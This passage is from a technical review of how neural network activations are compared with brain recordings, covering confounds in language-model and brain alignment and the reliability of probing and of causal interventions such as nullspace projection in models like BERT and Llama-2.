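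Selecting networks by their scores can make matters worse. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one due to sharing the brain's mechanism and one due to other things, such as a convenient spread of eigenvalues. If both parts vary equally across networks, then half of an above-average network's lead over the mean comes from mechanism, on average. If the second part has nine times the variance, only a tenth does. Choosing high scorers would still slightly favour the right mechanism in this simple model. The risk of a misleading score is greater when researchers optimise a network for the score itself, as Huang and colleagues did with Brain-Score.

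Training improves alignment with IT, so the claim that the field has only been rediscovering properties of regression goes too far. A high score shows something about which stimuli a network and a brain area treat as similar, but researchers have to test everything else separately. That includes how well a network can be used to control neurons, which is closer to what some researchers want from a model. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, report that networks that predict visual neurons accurately vary widely in how well the images they generate can drive those neurons.

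## The brain's language areas and language models

Neuroscientists know which brain areas take part in language comprehension, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, but not what these areas compute. They have no list of circuit properties for it like the one for grid cells. Language models learn to predict words from their context, and linear regressions from the models' activations predict activity in these brain areas, though researchers disagree about why.

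### Predictions close to the ceiling

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method of Brain-Score to 43 language models. They used three sets of recordings from people's language areas:

- Passages: ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time, 627 sentences in all.
- Sentences: five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 sentences, one word at a time.
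- Stories: five people listened to eight stories in an fMRI scanner.

The best model overall was GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. It scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. Earlier models had typically explained at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal.

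The ceilings were low, at correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. A perfect score on the passages therefore means a raw correlation of 0.32, which explains about 10% of the variance in the recordings. The ceilings were also extrapolated estimates, and Maier and colleagues found that a common estimator of this kind gives values that are far too low.

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. They concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the brain". Even untrained models with random weights predicted brain activity well above chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the transformer architecture contributes to the match.

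This trend across many models is stronger evidence than a single good fit. But the 43 models also differed in size, architecture and training text, and any of these could produce the trend. Antonello and Huth (2024) offer a rival explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* To predict words well, a model has to learn many features of language that are also useful for other purposes, but the brain may use the same features without predicting words.

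### Held-out sentences from familiar passages

The 2021 study assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the fitting set. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the words, such as slow changes in the fMRI signal. If the model's activations are also similar for neighbouring sentences, a regression can use this resemblance to predict the test responses.

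Suppose that the four sentences of a passage share a quarter of the variance in some voxel (the small block of tissue that an fMRI scan measures), and that the rest is independent noise. Someone who ignores the words and predicts the response to one sentence from the average response to the other three will get a correlation of

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25+0.75/3}}\approx 0.35,$$

which is above the estimated ceiling of 0.32.

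In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that has no information about the words. It gives each sentence its own number and then blurs the numbers within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences look alike and different passages have nothing in common. With shuffled splits, it predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

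To see whether the two models were predicting the same part of the signal, Hadidi and colleagues fitted them together and computed

$$\Omega = 1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}.$$

If GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance alone, the simple model 3% and both together 4.5%, then $\Omega$ is 62.5%. In the real data, the blurred labels accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained on the passages, over 50% on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Some of this overlap may still be linguistic, since sentences in one passage share a topic, but these splits can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of time.

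Holding out whole passages, sentences or stories fixes this. The blurred labels then predict nothing, by construction, and GPT2-XL does worse than before but still better than the labels. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, had reported a drop on the passages from about 0.35 with shuffled sentences to about 0.10 with held-out passages. Several of them had also worked on the 2021 study.

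Shuffling also changed which models and layers scored best. On the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with whole passages held out. The layer scores from the two kinds of split correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the activations for a sentence's tokens. Without shuffling, models that process text only from left to right lost their consistent lead over models that also use later words.

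The link to next-word prediction also weakened. With the corrected splits, it was significant only when the comparison included two static word embeddings, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. Among models that take context into account, the link was not significant in any of the three datasets. The trend behind the 2021 conclusion therefore came largely from the gap between static embeddings and models that use context.

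### Position, length and word meanings

Holding out whole passages does not show which features of a sentence account for the remaining score. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) started with the simplest features they could think of and added more complex ones step by step. The passages come from two experiments, with 384 and 243 sentences. For each experiment, the table gives the percentage of variance explained and the share of GPT2-XL's fit that the simpler features explain.

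| Features | Variance explained, 384 / 243 sentences | Share of GPT2-XL's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34 / 3.14 | 39 / 61 |
| Plus static word embeddings | 2.48 / 3.95 | 81 / 90 |
| Plus word senses | 2.60 / 3.98 | 86 / 93 |
| Plus sentence structure | 2.68 / 4.25 | 90 / 98 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 / 3.71 | |

In the 243-sentence experiment, sentence position, sentence length and static embeddings together fit the brain responses better than GPT2-XL did. Feghhi and colleagues computed these embeddings after replacing pronouns in the text with the nouns they stood for. Simpler embeddings without that step gave similar results, so matching most of GPT2-XL's fit required almost no processing of words in context.

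Sentence length and position also explain the surprising scores of untrained models. A transformer passes each token through units with an activation function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average output is about 0.28, not 0. The sum of the activations over a sentence's tokens therefore grows with the number of tokens, even when the weights are random. The activations also carry information about position, because the model adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, and a random vector marks a position as well as a learned one does. Sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the untrained model's fit in one experiment and 100% in the other, so its score is not evidence that the architecture computes anything the way the brain does.

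Hadidi and colleagues similarly found that, in the other recordings, word position and the number of words accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's fit on the sentences and nearly all of it on the stories, where the signal rises at the start of each story.

These results remove evidence for a shared mechanism, but they don't show that there is none. In many of the electrodes, activity rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. Word position predicts this rise, but a good model of comprehension might predict it too, so we can't tell from the recordings which one explains it.

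The criticism also applies to three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its splits. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase reviewed an earlier version of their paper and agreed about the error, but warned against generalising from small and unusual datasets. He pointed out that Caucheteux and King found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in fMRI data from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95.

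Better data do not settle why the models predict the brain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used about six hours of fMRI per person and held out whole stories. GPT2-XL's best layers still predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.31. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features and labelled each by what it responds to. The features labelled as semantic recovered 94% of the best performance. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found successful prediction in Mandarin, English and French, but a measure of how unexpected each word was did not reproduce the pattern of scores across layers. Both results fit feature discovery at least as well as they fit the idea that brains and models both predict words.

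### Four gates

A higher standard than prediction might separate these explanations. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes one called L-PACT, with four gates that a comparison must pass:

1. Prediction. The model's features must predict held-out responses better than simple baselines and a set of severe controls. These include random features with the same autocorrelation, the model's own features shifted in time, and features from text with its words shuffled. With $s$ for a score, the test is whether
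$$s_{\text{model}}-\max(s_{\text{baseline}},\,s_{\text{best control}})>0.$$
2. Cross-region profile. The model's alignment pattern across recording sites must resemble a brain site's pattern, as in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, and do so more closely than any control's.
3. Removal. Taking a candidate mechanism out of the model's features must harm the prediction of matching brain responses more than that of others. If removing surprisal (how unexpected a word is) lowers the score by 0.05 for responses linked to surprisal and by 0.04 for the rest, almost all of the damage is general.
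4. Reliability. The score must come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings, an idea related to the NeuroAI Turing Test.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a case that shows why removing information from a model is useful. Language models trained only on text predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that represents word length can predict activity in an area that tracks sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted the model's information about word length, the model no longer predicted this activity. The intervention showed that the prediction had depended on word length, though it changed only the model, not the brain.

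Jia applied the gates to six small language models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and three sets of magnetic or intracranial brain recordings. The final table listed 146 combinations, such as one model, one candidate mechanism and one group of brain regions. None passed any of the four gates. Looser rules would have produced many positive results. For example, 1,224 of 2,304 cross-region comparisons showed a positive similarity between model and brain, but in each of these at least one control did as well or better.

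Jia ran several positive controls to check that data could pass the gates at all. Simulated data with a planted signal passed all four gates. In the Brain Treebank dataset, a brain's profile from one recording run passed the profile and reliability gates when compared with another run. Word onsets and the loudness of speech also predicted some recordings, as expected.

Passing the controls is little evidence that the gates would detect a weak signal in real recordings, because the planted signal allowed a correlation of 0.99 with the simulated responses. In another dataset, Podcast ECoG, one person's brain failed the profile gate as a model of another person's, so a language model's failure at that gate is hardly informative.

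Comparing a model with the best of many controls also makes the prediction gate hard to pass. Suppose eight controls are equally good, and a model's true score is higher than theirs by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The highest measured score among the eight controls will, on average, be 1.4 standard deviations above their true score, so the better model will usually score below it. When Jia compared the models with the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of 414 prediction comparisons and 435 of the 2,304 profile comparisons passed, but still no row passed everything.

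A more basic limit is that the models barely predicted these recordings. Of the 138 prediction comparisons that used a correlation, only 35 had a positive raw score. In the magnetic recordings, which supplied 134 of the 146 final rows, the average score in the removal analysis was −0.0001 before removal and −0.10 after it, so removing a mechanism appeared to worsen predictions that were already useless. Jia's rules also required a row to pass the prediction gate before it could pass the removal gate, so the zeros are not independent failures.

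Also, few independent recordings met all the requirements. For each result about a language model, every dataset contributed only one independent unit, so there is no way to estimate how much the result would vary across people or sessions. Jia acknowledges this and says that the result is not a judgment on language models in general. L-PACT is a reasonable list of what a claim about mechanism needs, but its first application has little bearing on cases where models predict the brain well. The confound analyses are much better evidence that a high score can mislead.

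### Training models for the comparison

Researchers can also avoid some of the confounds in comparing ready-made models by training their own. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 models with the same small GPT-2 architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Five learned from simple English stories, and five each from Python, C, assembly language and machine code. The C, assembly and machine code sets contained the same functions. The study also included three models with random weights for comparison.

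Earlier work had found that models trained on code can predict brain responses to language, which suggested that abstract structure might matter more than language itself. If so, models trained on Python should predict the responses best, followed by those trained on C, assembly and machine code. If learning English matters more, the English models should do clearly better than the others. The table gives the correlation with held-out responses, averaged over the models' twelve layers.

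| Recordings | Random weights | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 separate sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Sentences, word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English scored clearly higher than models trained on code on the first two sets of recordings but not on the others, and the code models never ranked in the predicted order. The code models' correlation of 0.266 was no higher than that of untrained models with random weights. Parra therefore recommends reporting a score as a gain over an untrained copy of the same model. The English models' gain over untrained models was not significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because there were only three untrained models.

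Because Parra chose the training text, the difference between English and code can support the causal claim that, with this architecture and recipe, training on English raises the score on some recordings. A correlation across ready-made models could not support that claim. The control was imperfect, since the models went through the Python files almost seven times but saw only about a third of the assembly code.

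The experiment also does not identify what the English models learned that improved their score. Parra replaced every content word in the English stories with a made-up word, and the score on the passages did not fall. Shuffling the word order before training did not detectably lower the score either. With three models per condition, these tests could have missed a modest drop, but they do not support the idea that grammar or familiar words produce the gain.

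In another test, Parra copied all twelve layers of an English model into code models but kept the code models' embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The score stayed at about 0.07 or fell. Copying the English embeddings as well restored the full advantage. Retraining only the embeddings on English raised the code models' scores by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 for the same amount of further training on code. The layers and embeddings evidently have to match, so the gain can't be traced to a single place in the network.

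Controlled training can also directly test whether a model that predicts words well must also predict brain activity well. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their skill at language modelling. Good word prediction therefore does not require a model to represent language as the brain does. But these models, like the altered vision networks of Huang and colleagues, came from a deliberate search for exceptions, so they do not show what ordinary training tends to produce.

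### Sentences chosen to drive the language areas

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tested an encoding model in a way that depends less on the regularities of one set of stimuli. They measured fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted a regression from GPT2-XL's activations to the size of the response. They then used the regression to search for new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses. According to EL Gazette, they picked 250 of each from a collection of 1.8 million. When new participants read them, the sentences drove and suppressed activity in the language areas as predicted.

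Because the experimenters chose the sentences and then measured the responses, the result shows that these sentences cause stronger or weaker activity. It also shows that the regression generalises to new people and to sentences picked for being extreme. Shared passages can't explain the generalisation, since the sentences were not parts of passages and the participants were new.

Tuckute and colleagues set a somewhat easier test than Bashivan and colleagues, who used synthetic images and targeted individual V4 sites. Tuckute and colleagues selected existing sentences and targeted the overall response of the language areas, a single number for each sentence that many different models could predict correctly.

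Their own analysis suggests that some of those models might be based on surprisal and how well-formed a sentence is, which were key determinants of the response. The role of surprisal fits the idea that the brain predicts upcoming words, but unexpected sentences may also take more work to understand. If a regression on surprisal and well-formedness alone could be used to choose sentences that work as well, that would show which properties of a sentence the language areas respond to, but not whether they process it as GPT2-XL does.

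An untrained network would be another useful baseline. The 1,000 separate sentences in Parra's comparison come from this study. Networks with random weights predicted the responses to them at 0.274, against 0.325 for the networks trained on English. Using both kinds of network to choose sentences for new participants would show how much of the control over their responses depends on what the model has learned about language.

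## Grammar in language models: encoded information that is not used

Researchers had been probing language models for grammar for several years before others compared GPT2-XL with the brain. They began around 2015 with the vectors that represent single words and soon moved to the inner layers of networks. They typically fitted a probe for parts of speech or verb tense to the activations of a network trained for some other purpose. Barez and colleagues date the height of this work to 2016–2019. Researchers found many properties that probes could decode.

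Many researchers took high accuracy as evidence of what information the network encoded, and some took it as evidence of how the network worked. A well-known hypothesis was that BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, follows the same steps as a traditional language-processing program, handling parts of speech in its early layers. The networks in these studies are long outdated, but the objections to this reasoning apply to any network.

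### Random labels

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn the grammar task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes do this by also giving them a task with no grammar in it. The real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to every word in a collection of English sentences, using activations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If "dog" got the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can only succeed at this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

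They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe scored 97.2%, but the nonlinear probe could also memorise nearly any set of tags, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not help prevent this.

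ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe there relies on word identity. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of only 20.6.

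The control task does not measure the probe alone, because the probe can memorise tags only if it can identify the words from the activations. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that it was the more selective method, so the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn such tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control task with a measure of how much information is needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which directly penalises a complicated probe.

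Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

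High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own training, but it does not show whether the network uses the property. Selectivity depends only on the probe and its input activations, so deleting every later layer of the network would not change it.

### Properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a grammatical property was useless and checked whether probes could still decode it. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help distinguish the answers. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular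 objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large random samples of the full dataset.

The table gives probe accuracies for the networks that averaged their hidden activations over a sentence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Property | Trained on varied sentences | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
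| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four network designs, the largest drop was 2.6 points. Memorised words can't explain the accuracies, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. The automatic filter for tense agreed with an existing set of labels 89% of the time, so it may have missed a few present-tense verbs, but these would hardly teach a network to encode tense as well as a full mixture of tenses does.

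Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text and already carried a lot of grammar. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and whether tense had varied during training again made little difference.

They also built an artificial task to see how a network comes to encode irrelevant information. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could tell which strings contained a "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer hidden units. A network with spare capacity evidently encodes some of its input even when the task doesn't require it.

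These experiments show that a network can encode a property it did not need for its training task. They leave open whether a particular network trained on ordinary text uses tense, and answering that requires an intervention.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*, removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model does its job. For the removal they used iterative nullspace projection, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights form a matrix $W$ with a row for each label. If the rows are independent, the matrix

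$$P = I - W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W$$

deletes everything in an activation vector $h$ that the probe can read. The new vector is $Ph$, and $WPh = 0$ for every input. When the probe has a single row $w$ of length 1, this reduces to $h - (w\cdot h)\,w$. Another probe can often still find the property in what remains, so the method fits a new probe to $Ph$, projects again, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

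The method removes only linearly decodable information. In an early test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still produced the right word. In the main experiment BERT could see the word in question, so it started from 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. (A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another, such as subject or object.)

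| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
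| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded from a language model but goes unused. A probe detects them far more accurately than chance, but removing the information about them did not make the model's word predictions worse. Removing part-of-speech information did, mostly for short grammatical words. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

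The result for phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer, after which BERT only chooses a word. With the word hidden, removing boundaries there lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did, and removing them from the middle layers lowered it further. BERT probably uses phrase structure before the last layer and still encodes some of it there after it is no longer needed.

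Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was unrelated to importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss after removal was −0.09. This is weak support, because with six properties a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The accuracies are also hard to compare, since guessing the most common label is already right 86% of the time for names. If the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation becomes 0.77. A probe's margin over guessing may well indicate importance on average, although it can fail for a particular property, as it does for phrase boundaries.

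### What a removal has to get right

To support a conclusion about use, a removal must eliminate the property and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity. (This is a different selectivity from Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks.) They measure both with separate probes, fitted before the intervention to data that the intervention did not use. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with $k$ possible values, the completeness of a removal is

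$$1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\text{probe's output after removal},\ \text{equal probabilities}),$$

and its selectivity, for some other property, is

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\text{output after},\ \text{output before}),$$

where $m$ is the largest change that was possible. Suppose that a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after the removal of grammatical number. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.3, so completeness is only 0.4. If a probe for another two-valued property moves from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is $1-0.2/0.9=0.78$.

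In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) criticises the common shortcut of deleting only the direction that a probe found. This can leave the variable encoded elsewhere, which is easy to overlook. For example, if two units both hold a variable $y$, so that $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first unit, deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one recovers $y$ perfectly from the second unit. The network's output changes if it reads the first unit and stays the same if it reads the second, but the experimenter has not removed $y$ in either case.

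Jiang found this in small networks that tracked the depth of nested brackets or whether a string contained an odd number of ones. In one of them, deleting the direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, while a refitted probe still scored 100%. Some null results were also misleading. In a pretrained network, deleting one direction reduced performance by 0.02%, but repeated projection destroyed almost all of it. Across the two pretrained models, full removal reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

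Repeated projection removes a property more completely, but it can also destroy much other information. After 738 projections, BERT has lost nearly all of its 768 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment and found that for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the property. They then tried two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the average activation for each label from the average for the rest. In the example with $h=(y,y)$, that direction weights both units equally, so a single projection removes $y$ from both. LEACE also uses the labels and provably removes all linear information about them.

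When dependency labels were removed using 41 directions instead of 779, BERT got 79% of words right with mean projection and 87% with LEACE, compared with 94% when random directions were removed. Dependency labels therefore still appear to matter, but most of the original 87-point loss came from damaging other information in the process.

### When two properties go together

Correlated properties cause a harder problem, which the controls used in amnesic probing can miss. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may put weight on a correlated feature even when the right feature alone would allow perfect accuracy. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages both features.

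A version of the two-variable network from earlier in the report shows how misleading this can be. The first unit holds $a$, and the network outputs the sign of that unit. The second unit holds $b$ plus random noise with variance 0.45, and the network does not use this unit. As before, $a$ and $b$ are +1 or −1 and agree on 90% of inputs. A least-squares probe for $b$ should ideally read only the second unit, but because that unit is noisy and $a$ predicts $b$ well, the probe gives both units a weight of 4/9.

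Removing the probe's direction leaves the first unit with half the difference between the two units. Where $a$ and $b$ agree, they cancel and only noise remains, so the output is right half the time. Where they differ, it is almost always right. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 1 = 55\%.$$

An experimenter would conclude that the network uses $b$, and both of Elazar and colleagues' controls would support that conclusion. Removing a random direction instead leaves an average accuracy of about 77%, so the harm seems specific to removing "$b$". The other control gives the true value of the property back to the model and retrains its output layer to see whether performance recovers. Here accuracy recovers to about 97%, because $b$ and what is left in the units are together enough to determine $a$.

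Mean projection does somewhat better but still cuts the accuracy to 68%. No linear method can avoid the damage on these data, because $a$ predicts $b$, so removing $b$ completely also removes part of $a$. Fitting the probe to inputs on which $a$ and $b$ vary independently solves the problem. The probe then gives the first unit no weight, and removing $b$ leaves the output unchanged.

Canby and colleagues balanced their data in this way for the probes that checked each intervention. They studied how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree with the subject, "boy", and not with the nearer noun, "keys". In the final layer, iterative nullspace projection had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A related method, AlterRep, from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative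 Clause Representations* (2021), uses the same probes to switch number between singular and plural instead of deleting it. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72, and BERT then chose the wrong verb form almost every time.

They conclude that changing a property is more reliable than removing it, and their explanation is plausible. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives another possible sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so removing number creates activations unlike any that the network normally produces or the probes were trained on. This unfamiliarity may also make the completeness score for removal too low. If a probe is 90% confident every time but right only half the time, its output contains no information about number, yet completeness is only 0.2.

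*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where its own method of changing a property reached perfect completeness on tests of grammar. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removed syntactic information from sentence representations and found that a syntax probe then performed worse, while results on a test of meaning improved slightly. This is good evidence that the removal was selective, but the study measured the performance of probes, so it doesn't show that the model uses either kind of information.

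### Four conditions, applied to EEG models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies these ideas on a larger scale, to networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Clinicians have long described such recordings with hand-designed features, such as signal strength in a given frequency band. The study tested all 945 combinations of 63 of these features, three pretrained models and five tasks, including sleep staging and seizure detection.

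For each one, ridge regression found the layer from which the feature $z$ was easiest to decode. The removal then used the covariance $\Sigma_{hz}$ between that layer's activations and the feature:

$$h' = h - \Pi\,(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Pi$ projects onto the directions in $\Sigma_{hz}$. If the projection covers all of them, nothing in the layer covaries with the feature any more, and a linear fit to the same data has nothing to work with. The study calls a feature "representation-causal" if it meets four conditions:

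1. A probe decodes the feature well enough, and better than it decodes shuffled or random targets.
2. Removing the feature lowers the model's score on held-out recordings, with a confidence bound above zero.
3. The loss remains significant after correction for testing 63 features at once.
4. The loss is larger than that from removing a random subspace.

Probes decoded the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations, and 648 of those met all four conditions. In the other 199, nearly a quarter of the 847, the model encoded the feature, but the feature had no confirmed effect on the model's performance. Fifty of the 63 features were causal in all three models on at least two tasks.

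The fourth condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a random direction in a large layer usually carries little of the variation in the activations, while directions chosen for covariance with a feature tend to carry a lot. Jiang used a stricter control, comparing each probe direction with random directions along which the activations varied about as much. The EEG study also fitted new probes after each removal but did not require them to fail.

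The four conditions don't require that removing one feature leave the others intact, and many EEG features are closely correlated. In one model, all 63 features counted as causal for detecting seizures. In another case, removing any one of six features caused the largest loss, lowering the score from 0.70 to 0.17. It seems more likely that these removals all broke the model in the same way than that it depended equally on six separate features. When the study kept only one feature from each group of near-duplicates, the average effects were similar, but this doesn't show which feature in a group the model uses.

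A further test fitted a simple classifier to the causal features alone. On average, this classifier recovered 79% of the models' advantage over a classifier given random numbers, ranging from nearly all of it for depression to about half for stress. The clinical features therefore contain much of the information needed for the tasks. The test adds little evidence about what the models use, because a classifier given all 63 features, causal or not, scored within 0.04 of the causal-only classifier in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and task.

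## Birth years and belief states: accurate regression probes that change nothing

Canby and colleagues found that changing a property inside a network is a more reliable test than removing it. Quantities such as years suit this test because an account of a feature's role then predicts both the size and direction of the change that should appear in the output. Linear probes predict several quantities accurately from language models' activations. But when researchers change the activations along a probe's direction, whether the output responds can depend on how they fitted the probe.

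### A map and a fractal

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something like a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, taking the value that predicted best on examples left out of the fit. In the largest model, the held-out $R^2$ was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.89 for release dates, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes did little or no better.

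Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model need not use what a probe can decode. It might represent only which country a place is in, for example. A probe could then add up the country features, weighting each by its country's latitude, and put every place in the middle of its country. The map would be in the probe's weights and not in the model. To test this, they left whole countries out of the fit. They measured error as the share of other places whose predictions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. Leaving countries out raised this error from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right position relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates, which the researchers considered weak evidence for a real map. For dates, leaving out a whole decade of songs, films and books raised the same error less, from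 11% to 12%.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" looked for evidence that models use the information a probe reads, by searching for single units whose weights resembled the probe's direction. Holding one such unit in Llama-2-7B at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. This shows that the unit affects the output, but it doesn't test the direction the probe found.

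The second well-known result comes from a much smaller network with a fully known task. A hidden Markov process moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and produces a visible symbol at each step. The process called Mess3 has three states, each with its own symbol. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

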